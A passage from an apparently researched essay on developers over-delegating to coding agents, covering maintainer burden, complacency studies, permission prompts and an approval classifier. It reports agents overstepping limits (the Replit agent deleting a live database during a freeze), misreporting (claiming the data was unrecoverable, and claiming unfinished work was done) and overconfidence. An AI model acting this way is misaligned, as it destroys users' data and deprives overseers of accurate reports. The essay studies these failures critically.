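Complexity rose by similar amounts in all three groups, even where output barely changed. But in the projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the increase. Most of the projects adopted agents in spring and summer 2025, so the results also predate the current models.

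Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, comparing projects that kept written instructions for AI tools alongside their code with projects that didn't. In projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53% without such instructions and by 27% with them. The instructions may have helped, but disciplined teams are probably also more likely to write them.

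None of these studies recorded how much developers asked for at once or how closely they read the results. They measure the effect of adopting AI tools, and the adopters include careful teams that make small requests as well as careless teams that make large ones. Overreach could therefore account for most of the extra complexity or very little of it. Whatever its cause, the extra complexity makes code harder to review, especially for developers who understand it less because an agent wrote it.

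### The burden on open-source maintainers

In open-source projects, maintainers, many of them volunteers, often have to check work that someone else delegated to an agent.

*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes a surge in pull requests at Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data. The number of open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb, a maintainer, thinks most of the new pull requests came from short prompts, with little or no human review before submission. On some days, automated tests took more than seven hours to start because so many changes were waiting.

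Some of these changes were far larger than they needed to be. One began with more than 1,200 changed lines, and the version DataFusion merged had 191.

Most unwanted changes are small, though. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated work. It found 1,786, of which 11 were merged. The median pull request changed 37 lines. Maintainers gave size as a reason for rejecting only 37 of them, and some of those were rejected for being too small.

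These 1,786 pull requests came from 76 projects, and two projects accounted for about 42% of them. Raskin and colleagues call their count a lower bound because maintainers may reject slop without labelling it. Still, the small median size suggests that telling contributors to make smaller pull requests wouldn't relieve maintainers much. A contributor who submits ten short patches without understanding any of them is still overreaching, and someone else has to check all ten.

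Broader but less precise evidence also suggests a growing burden. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 294 projects and found that the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that maintainers merged was 18% lower from 2025 than earlier trends predicted. The study compares the periods before and after the start of 2025, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed around then. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which 234 contributors and maintainers estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated, a category that includes good AI-written changes as well as bad ones.

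Bug reports also take time to check. The chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week and some now get hundreds at once (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). Each can take a maintainer two to eight hours. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports after AI-generated ones overwhelmed them. But by April 2026, curl's lead developer said that the slop reports had stopped and that the project was getting more and more good ones, nearly all written with AI help. Better models, the end of the rewards, or both could explain the improvement.

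GitHub has responded by giving maintainers more control over what they receive. By February 2026, they could turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. In June, the company added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, according to its *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). Later that month, it let maintainers restrict who can open issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026).

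GitHub says in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that developers now merge over 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023, while each one still takes a person about as long to review. Some maintainers it quotes say the pull request limits have made their queues manageable, although GitHub chose the quotes.

The cap limits the number of pull requests but not their size, so a contributor can still submit one with 10,000 lines. It also doesn't stop someone from sending one pull request to each of several hundred projects, which GitHub says it is exploring ways to address. GitHub acknowledges that such restrictions can also shut out newcomers acting in good faith. DataFusion set its limit at three and closed neglected pull requests more aggressively, but its backlog was still growing at the start of December.

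### What went wrong in three incidents

An incident can involve an overly large request, missing review, excessive access or an agent that disobeys instructions. These causes need different remedies, but press accounts tend not to distinguish between them.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with the agent on Replit, a platform for making and running software. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a declared freeze on changes. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) adds that the agent had been told to show all proposed changes before making them. After the deletion, the agent claimed that the data could not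 be recovered.

The agent disobeyed instructions, but it could do this damage only because it had write access to the live database. The freeze was evidently an instruction rather than a technical lock. With read-only access, the agent could not have damaged the database even if it had disobeyed.

The accounts contain no evidence that any single request was too large. Code review wouldn't have helped much, because the damage came from a command rather than faulty code. Action approval might have prevented it, if the agent couldn't bypass the prompt.

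Lemkin did arguably overreach more broadly by relying on an agent whose statements he couldn't readily check. He seems to have believed the data was gone, but The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation described a way to roll back database changes. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a news article republished on a University of Alicante blog.

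Much of this story rests on Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. The AI Incident Database entry, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), reproduces a press article about his claims, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is also weak evidence, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for an action that doesn't reflect what caused it.

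In the second incident, several contributors to DataFusion submitted patches to the code that handles nested queries. Each patch added a special case for one kind of query and, according to Lamb, introduced new bugs that gave wrong results. The maintainers eventually stopped accepting these patches and began designing a general solution.

The requests behind these patches were probably too narrow rather than too large, because each patch treated a symptom and left the underlying design alone. Review was the weak point. Lamb suspects that contributors often don't check what their agents write, and says maintainers increasingly approve changes because another agent has approved them. Excessive access wasn't an obvious cause, since outside contributors can't merge their own changes. Nothing suggests that the agents disobeyed instructions.

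The third case, van der Lee's oversized RocketSim editor, is the clearest example of overreach because it combined too much delegated work with too little review. Van der Lee mentions no excessive access or disobedience by the agent. The damage was the mildest of the three cases, since van der Lee found the problems before merging the code and lost only time.

### How often this happens, and how human work compares

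Incident reports can't show how often overreach causes harm. They cover only damage that somebody noticed and made public, so silent defects may never appear in them. Nobody knows how many large, unchecked changes turned out fine, though some very large delegations, including rewrites of whole programs, have succeeded. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agentic Much?* that 22–29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. With use this widespread, a few disasters are likely even if the risk from each change is tiny.

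Incident reports also don't compare agents with human developers. People delete databases and submit bad patches too. Lamb notes that pull requests written entirely by humans often solve the wrong problem or treat a symptom instead of its cause.

The most useful comparison is *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents and 4,027 by people, from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects reverted 11.5% of the human changes within 90 days of merging them, compared with 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate. No agent's changes needed more follow-up work per line than people's, and 2.9% of the agents' changes contained patterns that suggest a security weakness, compared with 4.6% of people's.

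However, reviewers had already filtered these changes. By Kraishan's counts, projects merged 76% of the human pull requests but only 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's, so many of the worst changes may never have reached the code. Developers may also have given agents easier tasks. And 90 days is a short time to discover a duplicated component or a reusable reset token.

Kraishan's results are compatible with the rising complexity in the adoption studies, because Kraishan measured individual changes and those studies measured whole projects. Even if an agent's changes are as good as a person's, a team can end up with more faults to fix because there are more changes. At the company where the number of pull requests roughly tripled, an unchanged revert rate would mean about three times as many reverts.

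## Why do developers ask for too much and check too little?

A developer may check an agent's work less because the agent has usually been right, because it seems to save more time than it does, or because the developer gains too little from careful reading to justify the effort. Prompting can also be more enjoyable than reading, and some employers reward output. Tool design may strengthen all of these causes. They need different remedies. A reminder to look again might help someone whose attention has drifted, but it would only annoy someone who has decided that the diff isn't worth reading.

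### An agent that usually succeeds

The theory of automation complacency is much older than coding agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about people who oversee automated industrial plants, argues that operators won't monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

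Bainbridge also worried that operators who only watch a plant gradually lose the knowledge they would need to spot a fault or take over, because they learn how the plant behaves by running it. The most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, since people rarely have to step in. Before their experiment with planted faults, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and one described the same decline: "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

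Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review of the experimental research, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Developers are in this situation when they start a second agent, or answer email, while the first one works. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other things were also more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand, though the correlation was weak (0.24).

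According to the theory, developers catch a smaller share of an agent's faults when it usually succeeds, but the number they miss can still fall. Suppose an agent leaves silent faults in 20 of every 100 changes and the developer catches half, so ten get through. If a better agent leaves faults in only five and the developer, now more relaxed, catches one, four get through. Complacency does more harm if the developer responds to the agent's success by giving it larger and riskier work, because then the number of faults may not fall.

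Some evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people on GitHub who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests between January and July 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also made about 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone.

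But the agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* treats the drop in the number of comments as a sign of less careful reading, but better code also gives a careful reader less to say. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined the same reviewers' comments and found that they had become no shorter, no less technical and no less likely to ask for a specific change.

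Apparent complacency may also be a decision. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described checking an AI system's work at first and then concluding, "Okay, I can offload this." Another said that skipping the checks was "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. But a third said that when very busy, they might not notice they had stopped paying attention. The researchers had asked for examples of careless acceptance, so the interviews can't show how common it is, whether deliberate or unnoticed.

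### Overestimating the time saved

Developers may also delegate too much because they think AI saves them more time than it does. The best-known evidence is METR's trial, which ran from February to June 2025 and tested tools that are now far out of date.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 developers, who supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Developers forecast that AI would shorten the work by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had shortened the work by 20%.

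The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they were wrong about the difference AI made. This error may have affected how much they delegated, because using AI was optional on the tasks where it was allowed, and screen recordings showed them using it on about 84% of those tasks.

Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among five likely causes of the slowdown. They are less sure whether developers knowingly accepted slower work because it took less effort. A tired developer might sensibly make that choice.

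The trial is limited evidence about overreach. Developers with years of experience in a project have less to gain from AI than most, and the researchers asked for tasks of no more than two hours. They also measured time, not whether anyone requested too much or missed a fault. The trial shows that experienced developers can be wrong about whether AI is saving them time, but the link between that mistake and oversized requests is an inference.

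METR (2026) has since reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the most enthusiastic users were missing from the sample. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers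 who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

These problems forced METR to rethink the design. Its options include running shorter experiments with higher pay, giving everyone the same fixed tasks, and deciding whether AI is allowed developer by developer rather than task by task.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second experiment and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would help substantially. If that difference is real, developers had some idea of where to use AI. The estimates come from the same skewed sample, so they don't show how well developers judge the total benefit.

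The 19% slowdown is therefore too dated to be good evidence about current agents. It is unclear whether developers still misjudge the benefit. Their refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but the developers in the first trial also believed it was helping.

### Writing became cheap and reading did not

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) argues that code review used to work because senior engineers could read code faster than junior ones could write it, an advantage nobody had planned. Agents now write much faster than people read. In *Agent Psychosis*, Ronacher (2026), an open-source maintainer, complains of pull requests "that took someone a minute to generate and take an hour to review". Loy, in *The AI coding trap*, adds that programmers used to do much of their thinking before and while they wrote, but with an agent they have to work out what the code does afterwards.

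*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a measure of this imbalance called the verification tax:

verification tax = (automated checks + review + security checks + rework) / cost of generating the code

If checking and repairing a change costs $60 and the agent's run costs $3, the tax is 20. If the price of the run halves, the tax rises to 40, even though checking and repair still cost $60. A high tax can therefore mean that the agent is doing badly, or only that it has become cheap to run. A low tax isn't necessarily good either, because a team can lower it by skipping review.

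A developer can have a sound reason to skip it. Suppose a change has a 10% chance of containing a defect, a review has a 40% chance of finding it, and a defect that gets through costs ten hours. The average saving from a review is:

0.10 × 0.40 × 10 hours = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes

A 15-minute review is worth doing for the team, which comes out nine minutes ahead. But if the developer who requested the change would bear only half the loss, the review saves that developer 12 minutes and costs 15. Skipping it leaves the developer three minutes better off and everyone else 12 minutes worse off. In general, a review pays for the person doing it only if

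t < s × p × d × L

where t is the time it takes, s is that person's share of the loss, p is the chance of a defect, d is the chance of finding it and L is the loss. In the example, the developer would have to bear more than 62.5% of the loss before the review was worth it to them.

The right amount of checking depends heavily on these numbers. If a better agent halves the chance of a defect, the review saves the team only 12 minutes, and skipping it is right for everyone. If the defect is a reusable reset token that would take up 200 hours of the web shop's time, the same review saves eight hours. The calculation leaves out the time needed to repair what the review finds, which lowers the review's value, and what the reviewer learns about the code, which raises it.

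Oversized requests can also make checking less worthwhile. If a developer combines ten such changes into one request, reading them all takes 150 minutes and saves the team 240 minutes at a 40% detection rate. If the reviewer finds only 20% of the defects because there is so much to read, the saving drops to 120 minutes. That is less than the reading takes, so even the team would do better to skip the review, although smaller requests might have kept it worthwhile.

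In open source, the person making the request often bears very little of the loss. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes et al., 2026) describes the burden on reviewers as an externality, a loss that falls on someone other than the person who caused it. In the example, a contributor who would bear 5% of the loss gains only 72 seconds from a review. Rewards for reporting security bugs make the imbalance worse because they pay people to submit as many reports as possible.

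The numbers in this argument are invented, and few developers make such calculations, but there is some evidence that people's behavior roughly matches its predictions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with an AI system's output when checking took less effort or when they were more aware of the consequences of a mistake. It warns that researchers have rarely tested whether such findings about AI suggestions also apply to agents that act on their own. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees also said they checked less when the stakes were low or time was short.

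Wu and colleagues' survey results are harder to explain as developers carefully weighing effort against risk. The 65 respondents working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved agents' actions without close review more often than other respondents, for six of the seven kinds of action surveyed. The question was about approving actions rather than reviewing code, and some of these developers may have had other safeguards. But the share of all respondents who allowed agents a high degree of autonomy was only 12 percentage points lower for security work (39%) than for documentation (51%). Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy and differences between activities for only 2.1%, which suggests that habit matters at least as much as the stakes.

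Self-interest doesn't explain every careless pull request. Ronacher describes contributors who are confused when a maintainer turns them away, because they thought they were helping. They don't seem to have realized they were shifting work onto the maintainer, and telling them might change what they do.

### The pull of the next prompt

Several programmers compare coding agents to slot machines. Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, says developers have given up discipline for "a sort of addiction" whose goal is to produce the most code in the shortest time. Zechner isn't hostile to the technology, having created Pi, a framework for building agents (Willison, 2026). Ronacher recalls spending two months prompting excessively, losing sleep, and building many tools but hardly using them. LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026) describes small rewards that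 keep developers prompting late into the night.

The slot machine comparison has a plausible mechanism, since unpredictable rewards tend to keep people repeating an action. An agent's result is also uncertain, and another attempt takes only a sentence. Seeing the new feature on the screen is rewarding, whereas reading the diff is just work and may reveal problems. Wentland, in *Your coding agent is a slot machine*, argues that programming used to be too slow for this, because hours or days passed between starting something and seeing it work. Van der Lee's habit of sending one more prompt before lunch fits this pattern.

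But the comparison rests on argument and personal accounts, and Wentland calls it a metaphor, not a diagnosis. Zechner says agents became enticing once they could build whole projects. If unpredictability were what hooked people, an agent that nearly always succeeded should be less compelling than an erratic one. A simpler explanation is that making things is fun and has become much quicker. Zechner doesn't object to people using agents for fun on spare-time projects, but suggests that on serious ones developers limit the code they generate each day to what they can review.

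Research on how developers feel about working with agents is mixed. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), which recorded people's brain activity during vibe coding, reports evidence against the common beliefs that developers stay invested in a project when they stop writing its code and that delegation lowers their mental load. It suggests that people find their own choices rewarding, so they lose interest when the agent makes the choices. In Wu and colleagues' survey, about a quarter of respondents said that agents had both made coding more enjoyable and reduced their satisfaction with the work. A developer could be eager for the next result but have little interest in the code that produced it, which would encourage prompting and discourage review even if the developer weren't addicted.

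### Targets and deadlines

Output targets probably lead developers to check less. When management counts merged pull requests, as at the company He and colleagues studied, 15 minutes spent reading code reduces a developer's measured output immediately, while a defect that appears months later may not affect it at all. However, that study couldn't isolate the target's effect.

The survey provides only thin evidence that pressure leads developers to check less. Respondents who felt more pressure to keep up with others were more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand, but the correlation was only 0.21 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.35). The survey can't show which came first, and pressure to keep up with peers differs from pressure to meet a manager's deadline. One respondent, who thought AI created more work than it saved, added, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it."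 Among Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees, one accepted lower quality when rushing, and another feared falling behind people who used AI.

Pressure can also build up without anyone setting a target. Osmani cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, which showed that pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams went from low to high AI use. Osmani says nobody decided to stop reviewing, but reviewers couldn't keep up. Teams with disciplined practices fared no better. Osmani notes that Faros sells products in this market. Osmani's account doesn't make clear whether the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed pull requests or their share of the total. If it is the number, some of the rise would have happened anyway, because these teams were merging considerably more pull requests overall.

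A heavier review load may also make people less willing to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses practitioners' discussions to build a theory that more review work takes up more of developers' day, which lowers their motivation. One practitioner called reading 5,000 lines of AI-generated code after the fact "miserable". The theory is based on what developers believe about their work, and nobody has yet shown that the effect is as large as they say.

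Developers also overreach when they work for themselves, so employers can't be the whole explanation. Maganti's syntaqlite was a spare-time project, and Maganti still delegated almost all of its design at first.

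## Do current interfaces encourage large requests and quick approval?

Tool design affects employees and hobbyists alike, so it could explain some of the overreach that targets and deadlines don't. There is good evidence that developers approve an agent's actions quickly when it asks often, but much less that interfaces lead them to make larger requests or accept code they haven't read.

### From the text box to the finished change

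Several features of current tools could contribute to the mismatch Beck sees between editors and the work of reviewing. The developer can type "fix this typo" or "build a booking site" into the same text box, and nothing on the screen indicates that the agent is likely to fail at the second. The agent usually changes the files before anyone reads the changes, and it finishes with a confident summary. The developer can accept everything with one click, but reading it might take an hour. If the agent has also asked dozens of times for permission to run commands, the developer may be in the habit of clicking "yes".

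In *The design space of AI coding tools*, Henley (2025) sums up Lau and Guo's comparison of coding tools by saying that industry is converging on speed and polish while academic researchers explore new kinds of interaction. This focus may explain why companies haven't put more effort into review, but it doesn't show that their designs change what developers do.

The text box is the least tested of these features. No experiment seems to have randomly given some developers an ordinary text box and others one that asks them to split up large tasks, then compared their requests. Indirect evidence suggests that the box permits large requests but doesn't do much to cause them. The professionals whom Huang and colleagues observed kept their requests small even with ordinary agents, and van der Lee's enormous pull request grew out of small prompts. But about half the developers in Kumar and colleagues'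 study, most of them new to the tool, pasted in a whole issue, so a blank box may influence beginners more.

The evidence on one-click acceptance is also limited. It comes mainly from Balepur and colleagues' experiment, in which the few students who clicked "Accept All" understood their code less well.

Confident summaries are a better-documented problem. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 coding tasks, then asked a fresh copy of each model how likely its patch was to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but it solved 35% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's was 77%, and it solved 22%. Claude Opus 4.5's was 61%, and it solved 27%. Current models solve more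 tasks like these, so the gap may have narrowed.

With an ordinary review prompt, the models gave 72% of the patches that failed at least a 70% chance of success. When they were told to look for bugs first, that share fell to 45%, so companies could make agents' closing reports less confident. It is less clear that developers would then check more. Kaufman and Murali found that incomplete explanations made people more confident in their judgments of tests. This suggests that a confident closing report could discourage checking, but they didn't study such reports.

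### Could the tool give a warning?

A tool could warn developers before starting on a request that is too large, but such requests are hard to identify in advance. Kaddour and colleagues also asked the three models to estimate their chance of success before starting work, when they could read the project but not run its code. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%. The models' estimates had AUC scores between 0.53 and 0.64. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Warnings based on these estimates would often be wrong.

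*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) used a statistical model to predict whether Qwen3-Coder, an open model, would succeed at a task at least once in several attempts. The data covered 45,769 tasks.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request | 0.60 |
| Size and structure of the project | 0.84 |
| Size and spread of the correct change | 0.85 |
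| All three | 0.86 |

Nobody has the correct change in advance, but a tool could examine the project. The 0.84 score is probably too high, though, because Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by task rather than by project. The statistical model could therefore learn which projects were hard and be tested on those same projects. A warning that agents often fail in a particular project could be useful, but it wouldn't show whether today's request was larger than yesterday's. The low score for wording also doesn't prove that the request is uninformative, because the researchers measured its length and grammar, such as pronouns per sentence, rather than how much work it involved.

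A tool could also warn developers partway through the work. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) tested programs that predict failure from an agent's steps so far. Two typical ones scored 0.62 and 0.63, while a score based only on how many other models had failed the same issue reached 0.92. Once the difficulty of the issue and the ability of the model were known, the agent's steps added nothing measurable to the prediction. A tool can't use the higher-scoring method on new work, because no other models have tried that work.

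The lack of warnings is therefore at least partly a technical problem rather than careless design. All these methods also address only whether the agent will succeed. A password reset in a small web shop might count as easy, so no warning would go to the owner, who can't tell whether the reset tokens expire.

### How developers treat permission prompts

Permission prompts are the one feature with plenty of data, most of it from Anthropic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic says that by August users accepted 97% of prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The company concludes that many people approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

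You can't tell from an approval rate how carefully people read the prompts. Suppose one prompt in 200 is dangerous. A developer who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.5%, and one who never reads approves 100%. Real users approved 97%, so if one in 200 is right, many of the commands they refused weren't dangerous. They may have refused them because the agent was taking the wrong approach. When Wu and colleagues asked why developers step in while an agent is working, 65% said because it had misunderstood the task and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

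The rise from 93% to 97% means that the refusal rate more than halved. Growing carelessness could explain this, and so could better agents.

People's efforts to avoid prompts are stronger evidence that they find them tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. These users are approving actions in advance rather than approving each one quickly, and one decision removes hundreds of later ones.

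Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that checking defeats the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

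Most respondents (77%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain higher privileges than at other requests. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. The warning applies to any tool that uses past approvals to decide what it may do without asking.

Some prompts are also hard to judge, even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Prompts typically show a command rather than its effects. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever that script contains. Because the collection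 consists of mishaps, it doesn't measure how often automatic approval causes no trouble.

### People against the classifier

Anthropic's experiment, mentioned at the start, tested attention more directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

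The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as automation complacency predicts. However, people who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so part of the drop may reflect a larger share of fast clickers among those still being tested, rather than fatigue.

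The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The result is bad enough that, even allowing for both factors, the permission prompt is probably a poor safeguard in long sessions.

People do much better under other conditions, though. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, from an agent doing office work. In one scenario, the user had said an auditor could receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient was allowed and the filename looked harmless, but the agent had filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier. Each participant saw one of four kinds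 of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

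Much of the quick approval in this experiment came from prompts that left out information people needed, and adding it produced most of the improvement. Reorganizing the information may have helped further. The adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People also took about twice as long to make the better decisions.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. (Yan uses "overreach" to describe the agent's behavior, not the user's.) People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. In another group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the user.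 It passed on all seven unrequested actions, but this didn't help much because users blocked only 53.9% of them.

Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Among the people who approved actions one at a time, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They were judging actions by their consequences, which is different from approving a destructive command without noticing it.

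Participants in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues also saw bad requests constantly, which gave them a reason to keep reading. Anthropic's single planted command is closer to ordinary work. If one prompt in 200 is dangerous and each takes 16.3 seconds to review, a developer spends about 54 minutes on prompts for every dangerous one. At 33.2 seconds each, the total is nearly two hours. Clearer prompts are therefore unlikely to fix the problem unless there are also fewer of them.

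### Automatic approval becomes the default

Anthropic responded by no longer asking users for approval in most cases. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had set a different default. Enterprise customers and those using its models through cloud providers still had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those three plans.

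Anthropic also cites real sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would fall even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

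The classifier also does worse on less obvious cases. In March, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic wrote at the time that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". Anthropic has since improved the classifier, and its August comparison was with typical users, who evidently don't check every action.

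Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer unattended runs. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and presents this as a benefit, but doesn't show that the results are better. Because of the company's interest, someone outside it should repeat the experiment that found 143 refusals in 1,053, though that interest alone is no reason to disbelieve the count.

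Even the satisfied customers in Vorwerck's article don't use auto mode for everything. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. One at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same before Claude sends a code review to another team.

The new default also affects code review, which Anthropic's comparison doesn't address. Claude Code used to ask before modifying files or running commands. In auto mode, it edits files inside the project folder without asking the developer or having the classifier check the edits, on the grounds that developers can review them later through version control. The old prompts at least gave the developer a reason to look at each edit before the agent made it.

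Losing the approval prompts for individual edits may not matter much. Someone who approves nearly everything probably wasn't studying the edits, and reading a change in fragments is a poor way to understand it. But the web shop's owner could now finish the task without seeing any of the password reset code unless they chose to open the diff.

### Approving commands and judging code

The 97% approval rate doesn't show that developers accept code carelessly, because they can approve an agent's actions without close review and still review its code carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, yet 61% of them often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure for the other respondents was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

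The 61% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it would include a developer who approves web searches without close review but checks everything else. Respondents were most likely to skip close review when approving internet and external tool access (36%) and least likely when approving access to passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Wu and colleagues point out that quick approval can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions.

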